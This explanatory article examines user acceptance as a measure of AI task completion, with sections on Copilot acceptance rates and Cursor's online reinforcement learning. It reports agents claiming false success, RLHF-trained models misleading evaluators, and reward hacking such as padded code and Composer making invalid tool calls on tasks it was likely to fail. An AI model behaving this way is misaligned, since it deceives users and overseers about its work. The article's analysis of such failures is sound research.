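# User acceptance as a definition of task completion for AI assistants and agents

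## What it means to define completion by what users accept

User acceptance is a common measure of whether an AI system has finished a task. An AI assistant answers questions or suggests text and code, while an AI agent also acts, for instance by editing files, filling in web forms or issuing refunds. A company that runs such a system for thousands of people cannot inspect every piece of work, so it counts something users do afterwards, such as keeping suggested code or no longer writing to the support desk. An acceptance signal is an act of this kind, or its absence, that the company records as approval of the system's work. A task is complete, however, only when it is done as the person needed, whether or not anyone noticed. A false completion is a task that the company's records show as completed when the work is missing or wrong.

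### Why companies turn to the user

Engineers use the number of completed tasks to decide whether a new version of an assistant is better than the last one, some vendors charge by it, and some developers train the next model on it. The designers of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, write a check for each task in advance, but customers' everyday requests have no check written for them.

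The easiest substitute for user acceptance to obtain is the agent's own report that it has finished, but it is a poor one. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that researchers had altered. In one test, the agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order status. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared the task finished in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Failure rates on ordinary websites are presumably lower.

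Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five such judges on transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations, asking whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, largely because the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, so the transcripts did contain usable evidence of whether the agent had completed the task.

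Programmers can also run tests, and experts can review the work by hand. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, compares these options in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It says that tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool but check only a small part of what the user wanted, while expert review goes deeper but cannot scale. The team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because the intention is theirs.

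Users do have authority over whether a task is complete, and a fixed check can miss what they know. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users, who asked browser-operating agents for the same set of tasks in their own words. One simulated user, a retired person hiring a freelancer, wanted a fixed price confirmed before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The benchmark's checker recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave the agent five out of five. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases that lost points.

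So there is a good case for measuring completion by the user's response, which is also cheap and quick to collect. But it is available for every task only if the company decides what ordinary behaviour, including doing nothing, will count as, because explicit verdicts are rare. In a sample of 400,000 conversation turns, *UXBench* (2026) found that clicks on "like" and "dislike" were extremely sparse compared with users' other actions, which were ambiguous.

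### Operational definitions

A decision of that kind produces an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. "Resolved means no reply for 24 hours" is an example. The idea comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to establish new measures before he could tell what pressure he had reached.

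Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, used length as his main example. To find the length of a house lot, someone lays a rod along it end over end and counts. He argued that fixing this procedure also fixes the concept, which is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". He concluded that two different procedures define two concepts, which in principle should have separate names. He allowed them to share a name where both could be carried out and gave the same numbers. He also drew on Einstein's point that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer measuring them, although people had long treated simultaneity as a fact about the events alone.

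Defining completion this way appeals to support desks because two analysts who apply the same 24-hour rule to the same log will get the same count. Bridgman's strictness about separating concepts measured by different procedures is also useful here. "The customer clicked yes" and "the customer did not write back" are different procedures, and counting both as "resolved" on a dashboard assumes that they agree, which someone should check.

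The standard objection is that a procedure cannot be the whole meaning of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it were, the procedure would be valid by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether it is valid. A customer's case would be resolved even if they gave up after a day and never got the refund. Bridgman later admitted that his formula, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far". Psychologists who had adopted his idea came to treat operational definitions as provisional tools and to ask whether a measure fits with everything else people mean by the concept, which they called construct validity.

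In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to AI. They separate the loose background idea, an explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting number. At the support desk, the background idea might be that customers get help, the explicit definition that the problem is gone, and the instrument a 24-hour timer. Separating these lets a team debate whether the definition is right apart from whether the timer measures it. A team that goes straight from the idea to the timer adopts a definition without debating it.

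In practice, measures sometimes fail to match the concepts they are meant to capture. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes how its research team had judged voice assistants for older adults by how often people used them. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and their counts were high because they kept repeating failed requests.

### Five questions to ask of an acceptance definition

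What an acceptance rule measures depends on which act counts as acceptance, who performs it, what that person could see, how the company treats silence, and what it divides the total by.

It matters which act counts as acceptance because users perform different acts for different reasons. Someone may keep code because it is right, or because it is a convenient starting point for something else. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of assistants for cooking and household repairs, ratings clustered around 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly left ratings after a very good or very bad experience.

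Completion can also depend on whose acceptance counts. In the same study, outside annotators scored conversations lower than users did, with an average of 2.7, which the researchers attributed to stricter criteria. Sometimes the person who acts is not the person the system is for. In the work with older adults, frequent use by a care partner counted as success for a person with mild cognitive impairment, even if that person had never touched the device.

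A user's acceptance can only establish as much as the user was able to see. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had put the changes on a different branch, or line of development, from the one the contributor's proposed change was tracking. A user who read only the report had no reason to object. Advani found the same pattern in customer service, where the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the actual state. Because telecom is only one domain, Advani wants results from more domains before attributing the difference to the customer's ability to check.

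Silence needs its own rule, including an observation window, which is the time after the system's last action during which a response, or the lack of one, counts. Researchers disagree about how much to infer from silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a model that reads users' reactions to treat silence, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort as no clear verdict. The Qwen Team counts it as implicit approval when a user takes the result and immediately adds a new requirement.

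The choice of denominator can then greatly change the acceptance rate. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) gives the natural formula, successful tasks divided by all tasks, but leaves open whether an abandoned conversation counts as a task. In the Qwen Team's data, 76.6% of user replies to a coding assistant after the opening requests were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. If neutral and positive replies both count as acceptance, the rate is about 80%. If neutral replies are excluded, it is about 15%. The team published neither rate, and neither is a sensible estimate of completed work.

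### Complete, and complete as far as the user can tell

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and does 70 of them properly. Users accept 90% of those 70 and 40% of the other 30.

| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Not done | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The 75% acceptance rate is close to the true rate of 70% partly by luck, because 12 false completions and 7 good results that users turned down nearly offset each other.

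If the failures become harder to spot and users accept 80% of them, accepted failures rise from 12 to 24. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 87%, although the agent still completes 70 tasks. The share of accepted tasks that are actually complete falls from 84% to 72%.

In symbols, if $c$ is the share of tasks done, $a$ the share of done tasks that users accept and $f$ the share of failures that they accept, the acceptance rate is

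$$A = ca + (1-c)f.$$

A company that observes only $A$ cannot work out $c$. If it assumes that $f$ is still 40%, it will read the rise to 87% as an improvement from 70 completed tasks to 94, because 94 completed tasks would have produced the same rate. This problem is worse than random slips by users because the added errors all push the count upwards. To distinguish a real improvement from a rise in $f$, somebody has to check a sample of accepted tasks by other means.

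### What happens when acceptance becomes the reward

Training can make failures harder to spot, though this can also happen by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and the training process scores the attempt with a number called the reward. It then adjusts the model to make actions with high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at whatever earns reward. If a user's acceptance earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, each of the 12 false completions in the table strengthens the behaviour that produced it as much as a real completion does.

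Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as exploiting "omissions or artifacts" in the measured objective. The Qwen Team saw a simple case when training models to build web pages, with a judge scoring the source code and static screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a live browser did not have this weakness.

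Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's opinions. Usually, paid raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare answers because people are inconsistent when they give scores. A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and then supplies the reward during the main training, so nobody has to read every answer. The reward therefore reflects the raters' limits as well as their preferences. Raters have little time and context, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that an even split between two answers may mean only that the raters could not see the difference.

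Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something close to the 100-task example with real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards built to imitate human judgement. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On items that the models got wrong both before and after training, mistaken approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two question-answering set-ups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. This happened even though the evaluators earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Those programs were harder to read, and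 even the wrong ones could pass the few tests an evaluator thought to write. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

One response is to reward real-world outcomes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that having raters judge actions before seeing their consequences limits the model, which cannot discover strategies the raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. These rewards don't depend on a rater's opinion, so the rater's blind spots should not affect them. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users' satisfaction could correct the choice of signals over time. The reply essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment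 problem* rejects their view that making powerful agents follow human wishes is, in broad terms, a solved problem.

Users' verdicts can help improve a model. The Qwen Team trained a coding model to favour the kind of work users had approved and avoid the kind they had rejected. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems graded by tests, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training that ignored the verdicts. The users were senior engineers at the company, who were well placed to judge code.

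Silver and Sutton count people as part of the environment. A user who says whether a cake was tasty supplies a grounded reward, because that user has eaten it. Their long list of possible signals includes likes and visits as well as profit and energy consumption. Whether a like belongs there depends on when the user gives it. A customer who presses thumbs-up after reading that a refund is on its way won't know whether the money has arrived until it does or doesn't appear on a bank statement days later. The customer is judging the response before seeing its consequences, much as a paid rater does.

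## GitHub Copilot: a suggestion counts when the developer presses Tab

Programmers who use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, usually accept code before they have run it. When the programmer pauses, Copilot displays a suggested continuation in grey text at the cursor. Pressing Tab inserts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts.

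Makers of earlier completion tools tracked similar numbers. Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, for example, had a "click-through rate" of 10%. The measure in its present form comes from Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022). They wanted a number they could collect from every user and that would reflect whether Copilot made people more productive.

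### From the screen to the file

Copilot logs a series of events for each suggestion. The averages below cover 2,047 users over four weeks.

| Event | What it means | Average per user |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The software detects a point where a suggestion might fit | 13,085 |
| Shown | A suggestion appears on screen | 1,872 |
| Accepted | The developer adds it to the file | 504 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | Less than 33% of it has changed | 434 |
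| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | Less than 33% of it has changed | 382 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | It is still there exactly as suggested | 329 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | It is still there exactly as suggested | 241 |

Copilot also checked after two and five minutes. The 33% refers to edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in code usually takes one character, so the line still counts as mostly unchanged even if the change fixed a bug.

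The average user accepted 27% of the suggestions shown. After ten minutes, 20% of the suggestions shown were still in the file mostly unchanged, and 13% were completely unchanged. As a share of the opportunities to show a suggestion, the acceptance rate was only 4%.

The average user altered or deleted 263 accepted suggestions within ten minutes, 175 of them within the first 30 seconds. Persistence, which is whether accepted code is still in the file after a set time, reflects these changes. It is still a weak test of quality, because a developer may delete correct code after a change of plan or keep wrong code that nobody has run yet.

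A suggestion is also much smaller than a task. Accepted suggestions averaged about 50 characters, roughly a line of code. A developer could accept half of the suggestions and still build a feature that never works, or finish the feature while rejecting nearly all of them.

### Checking the rate against the developers' opinion

To find out whether any of these numbers reflected productivity, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people using Copilot's free preview. Ziegler and colleagues could match 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for perceived productivity. They calculated how strongly each usage measure correlated with that score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

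| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of shown | 0.22 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the scores, although it accounts for only about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared). The measures in the second and third rows correlate nearly as strongly, partly because a suggestion has to be accepted before it can persist, so they include the acceptance rate. The last two rows measure persistence only among accepted suggestions, and it has almost no correlation with how productive developers felt.

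This surprised the researchers, but in hindsight they thought it made sense, because a useful template to tinker with may help a developer more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. That is a fair argument against treating every edit as a failure.

A more basic limitation of the survey is that the same people judged Copilot twice, first by pressing Tab and later by reporting how productive they felt. Someone who likes the tool may accept more suggestions and also report higher productivity. The comparison included no tests, code reviews or measured task times, so the correlation is between one opinion and another. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity, and they cite an earlier experiment in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. They recommend acceptance rate for coarse monitoring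 and claim only that it indicates some underlying quality. They note that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be more productive as a result.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, added a measure of task completion that did not depend on acceptance. They gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models. A task counted as complete when the code passed tests that the participant could not see. Participants generally worked faster with models that scored higher on standard benchmarks. But acceptance rates were related to how helpful participants found the model, and not reliably to how well participants performed. The tasks were small and self-contained, so the result may not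 apply to a large company's code base, where developers have more context and more reason to be careful.

### The same model, accepted at different rates

Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. For the same model, Ziegler and colleagues found an average acceptance rate among users in the United States of 23.5% at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours.

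Once the researchers took each user's habits into account, the hour itself mattered very little, but coding at an unusual time for that user did matter. This does not support the explanation that people accept more suggestions in the evening because they are more relaxed. People who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they coded at a weekend, so the higher weekend average seems to come mainly from who is coding then, and perhaps from what they are working on.

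A company that compared a new version's weekend figures with the old version's Tuesday figures could mistake the higher weekend acceptance rate for an improvement. GitHub's A/B tests avoid this error by giving different users the old and new versions over the same period, but they don't remove differences between groups of users. For instance, acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in some other languages. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company trying to raise one overall rate may serve the most popular languages well and neglect the rest, and they recommend checking each group separately.

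Acceptance depends even more on what the programmer is doing when the suggestion appears. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of sessions in which 21 programmers had later labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking about their code or looking at documentation. A statistical model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the code and the suggestion alone, and 84% of the time when it also had the programmer's label. Copilot's logs do not record what the programmer was doing, so a programmer can accept one suggestion and reject an identical one for reasons that GitHub cannot see.

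### How to raise the rate without helping anyone

Ziegler and colleagues predicted that a developer of such a tool could inflate its acceptance rate by cutting every suggestion in half and offering the two parts one after the other. Suppose Copilot shows ten suggestions and the user accepts three, or 30%. After the cut, the three good suggestions become six acceptances. The seven bad ones still produce about seven rejections, because a user who rejects the first half never sees the second. The rate rises to 6 out of 13, or 46%, but the user gets the same code and has to press Tab twice as often.

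Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this prediction. Using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, they trained a model to predict how likely a programmer was to accept a suggestion. They then took 164 programming problems with known correct solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used the model to pick the fragment most likely to be accepted. When the model had only the problem description, its choices were spread fairly evenly across all lengths. When the file already contained at least one line of the solution, the chosen fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first token (a word or part of a word). The researchers note that their model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. They also did not train a code-writing model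 on these scores, so the experiment shows the direction of the incentive but not how strongly it would affect such a model.

Hiding suggestions that the programmer would probably reject also raises the acceptance rate. The same team designed a filter to do this. In one setting it hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. If a programmer would accept 225 out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter hides 529, including 46 of those 225. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, so the rate rises from 22.5% to 38% while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a fifth. (The paper reports a new rate of 45.6% and calls it a probable overestimate, but its own figures imply 38%.) The programmer may still be better off without the 483 unwanted interruptions, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether avoiding them is worth losing 46 suggestions the programmer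 would have accepted.

The same pattern appears in figures that GitHub published in 2025 for its "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code as well as new code at the cursor. With the May release, suggestions appeared at a rate 18.8% lower and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. With the November release, the first rate fell by 24.5% and the second rose by 26.5%. If these are relative changes, as they appear to be, users accepted about as many suggestions as before in May and about 4.5% fewer in November. GitHub had deliberately reduced the number of suggestions after users complained of too many, and users also hid suggestions less often after both releases. The releases therefore probably improved Copilot by making it less distracting, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that it was contributing a quarter more code.

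In October 2025, GitHub wrote in *The road to better completions* that it had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It had since realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions", and users had said the approach did not meet their needs. GitHub kept acceptance rate as one of several measures and added accepted-and-retained characters, which counts how much suggested text stays in the code. Its new model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

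Splitting a suggestion in half does not increase the number of retained characters, since the two halves contain as many characters as the whole. Code that the developer accepts and soon deletes does not count either, although GitHub does not say how long a character must remain to count as retained. Persistence had done worse than acceptance in the 2022 survey, but that result concerned how well each measure matched developers' opinions of an existing model. GitHub was now choosing a measure to improve, and the easiest way to improve an acceptance rate is often to offer less.

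GitHub reports that an early version of the new model, trained with reinforcement learning, learned to write longer completions padded with comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The company called this reward hacking and added penalties for needless comments. It says the reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, but does not say that it included retained characters, so the new measure did not necessarily cause the padding. But counting retained characters favors longer completions and could reward the same padding, because a harmless comment may stay in a file for years if nobody bothers to remove it.

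### Flaws that the developer cannot see when pressing Tab

Insecure code is a hard case for any acceptance measure because it usually runs normally until somebody attacks it. A developer can try the code, see the right output and keep it.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than developers without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. A survey of these developers' opinions would therefore have made the assistant look good on security, even though it did harm there. The experiment used tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and some ways of writing requests led to safer results, according to *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the evidence.

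Bappy and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which Serafini and colleagues planted insecure code in ChatGPT's answers. Many developers trusted it, including suggestions to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data. Fewer used the insecure code when they received security prompts and guidelines.

Without such a prompt, even people who know the risks may not raise them. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first request, not even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. The engineers now thought about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. The decision to accept code therefore matters more than it did when programmers had to think through each line to type it.

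Many developers do not check a suggestion for security problems before accepting it. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about next edit suggestions. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% said they skimmed the code or rarely examined it. The researchers also tested four commercial code editors, including Copilot, in situations designed to produce insecure suggestions, and got them about 78% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, where most code is less sensitive and the situations are not designed to produce flaws. None of these studies gives the share of ordinary accepted suggestions that contain a security flaw, and it cannot be calculated from a company's acceptance log.

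### Believed speed and measured speed

Speed should be easier for developers to judge than security, because they experience the time directly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most who used AI chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude models of the time.

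Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They recorded their own time for each task, including time spent on any fixes that a reviewer requested before the project accepted the change.

Becker and colleagues found that the developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but misjudged the difference AI made. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

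This matters for Copilot's acceptance rate because GitHub had validated it against developers' agreement with statements like "I complete tasks faster". METR's developers would presumably have agreed with that statement, though on average it would have been false. The trial did not test acceptance rate, and its participants used chat and agents more than single-line completions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is a real benefit and might have made the work feel faster. Becker and colleagues caution that large, mature projects staffed by developers who know them intimately are an unusually hard setting for AI, and that people working on new or unfamiliar code might well be faster with it.

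Newer tools seem to have changed the result. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than these averages because the study missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to join for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off, and found that time records became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. In its *February 2026 progress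 report*, METR still took the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially.

It is unknown whether developers now judge the size of that speedup correctly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. This measure leaves out time saved on tasks that hardly needed doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Measuring the real gain would require developers to do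 a random half of their tasks without AI, which a growing share refuse to do.

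## Cursor: acceptance becomes the training reward

GitHub used acceptance mainly to measure Copilot and to choose between versions of it. Cursor, a rival code editor, trains its models directly on acceptance, so the suggestions programmers accept in the morning help determine what the model suggests that afternoon. The company has done this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

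### How Tab learns from its users

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts the next change. If it is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction as a suggestion. The model handled over 400 million requests a day when Shomil Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described its training, which repeats four steps:

1. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users.
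2. The editor records which suggestions they accept and which they reject.
3. The training process turns each response into a reward and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor deploys the adjusted model and starts again.

Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Most language model developers instead train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements, and release a new model every few months.

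Cursor needs the speed because of the mathematics of its method, a policy gradient. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method relies on this equation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward, $J$. Cursor can estimate the right side from its logs. For each suggestion, it calculates the change in weights that would make that suggestion more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results. A negative reward reverses the change. The average has to cover actions chosen by the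 current model, so after an update Cursor has to collect new responses instead of reusing the old logs.

### The 25% threshold

Unwanted suggestions distract the programmer, so a good model also has to withhold them. In 2022, Copilot used a separate filter for this. According to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jain and colleagues cite, the filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jain and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They used the reward to train the Tab model itself not to produce suggestions that users would reject.

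In their illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing. One accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and a company that wants fewer interruptions can choose a higher threshold. For example, rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one would set it at 40%. The model isn't given a rule about 25% or asked to estimate $p$, but Jain and colleagues presume that it learns some internal equivalent.

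The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. Under the simple version, splitting a good suggestion into two halves that are both accepted would earn 1.50 instead of 0.75, a weakness that GitHub's researchers had predicted for acceptance rate. Accounting for size may prevent this, but Cursor has not published the formula.

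The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative change and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Fewer interruptions are an improvement. But Cursor describes its success by how many suggestions the model showed and how often users accepted them, which is also what the training reward was based on. Neither figure measures whether the accepted code worked.

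### When a wrong suggestion earns more than a correct one

The numbers in this example are invented, and the rewards are those of the simple illustration.

| Suggestion | How often it is correct | How often users accept it | Average reward | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and familiar | 40% | 50% | +0.25 | Show it |
| Correct but unfamiliar | 100% | 20% | −0.05 | Show nothing |

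Over ten appearances, the familiar suggestion receives five rewards of 0.75 and five of −0.25, a total of 2.5. The unfamiliar one receives two rewards of 0.75 and eight of −0.25, a total of −0.5. The model therefore learns to show the familiar code, which is wrong more than half the time, and to suppress the unfamiliar code, which always works.

The calculation doesn't use the correctness column. If the familiar suggestion were correct 90% of the time and users still accepted it half the time, its reward would still be +0.25. Correctness affects the reward only when programmers recognise it before pressing Tab. They often notice errors such as a misspelt variable or an irrelevant line, so training discourages these. It doesn't discourage security flaws in the same way, because few programmers check for them before accepting.

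A suppressed suggestion also has little chance to recover. As the model makes it less often, Cursor collects fewer responses to it, including from programmers who have since learned the technique it uses and would now accept it. Policy gradient methods keep some randomness in the model's choices, so the suggestion may still appear occasionally.

### Composer learns from what users do next

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor had extended its approach to its agent, Composer. But Composer may read a dozen files, run commands and edit code in several places before its user responds, so a single accept or reject gives little information about which part was good.

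Developers usually train coding agents on simulated sessions, in which the model attempts prepared tasks on a copy of a code base. Jackson and colleagues note that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then benchmarks the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Users' responses are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of them.

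Cursor has not published this reward either. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor measures an agent's quality in live tests, and the rewards may use similar signals. One measure is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the code base after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, and a user pasting in a stack trace, the error report from a crashed program, as reliable evidence of failure.

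The stack trace is much better evidence than a press of the Tab key, because the user has run the code and seen it fail. This makes the trace a grounded signal in Silver and Sutton's sense. Moving on is weaker evidence, because some users will have tested the feature first, while others will have trusted the agent's summary.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users, and reported these changes:

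| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code base | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 20% of replies were dissatisfied before, roughly the share of negative replies in the Qwen Team's data, then 19.4% would be dissatisfied afterward. An improvement of that size is useful in a product with many users, particularly one that updates several times a day. But the first two measures probably overlap with the reward, so their improvement shows that the training moved users' responses in the intended direction, not how many more tasks Composer completed.

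### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these calls could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A discarded example doesn't affect the weights, so training never directly rewarded the broken calls. The likely explanation is that the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 1. When training made failed attempts less likely, other actions had to become more likely, and training never made broken calls less likely.

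This would happen mostly on difficult tasks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure, and in effect 0 for a broken call. If Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so a broken call is the better choice. If it succeeds 90% of the time, an honest attempt averages +0.8, and a broken call is the worse choice.

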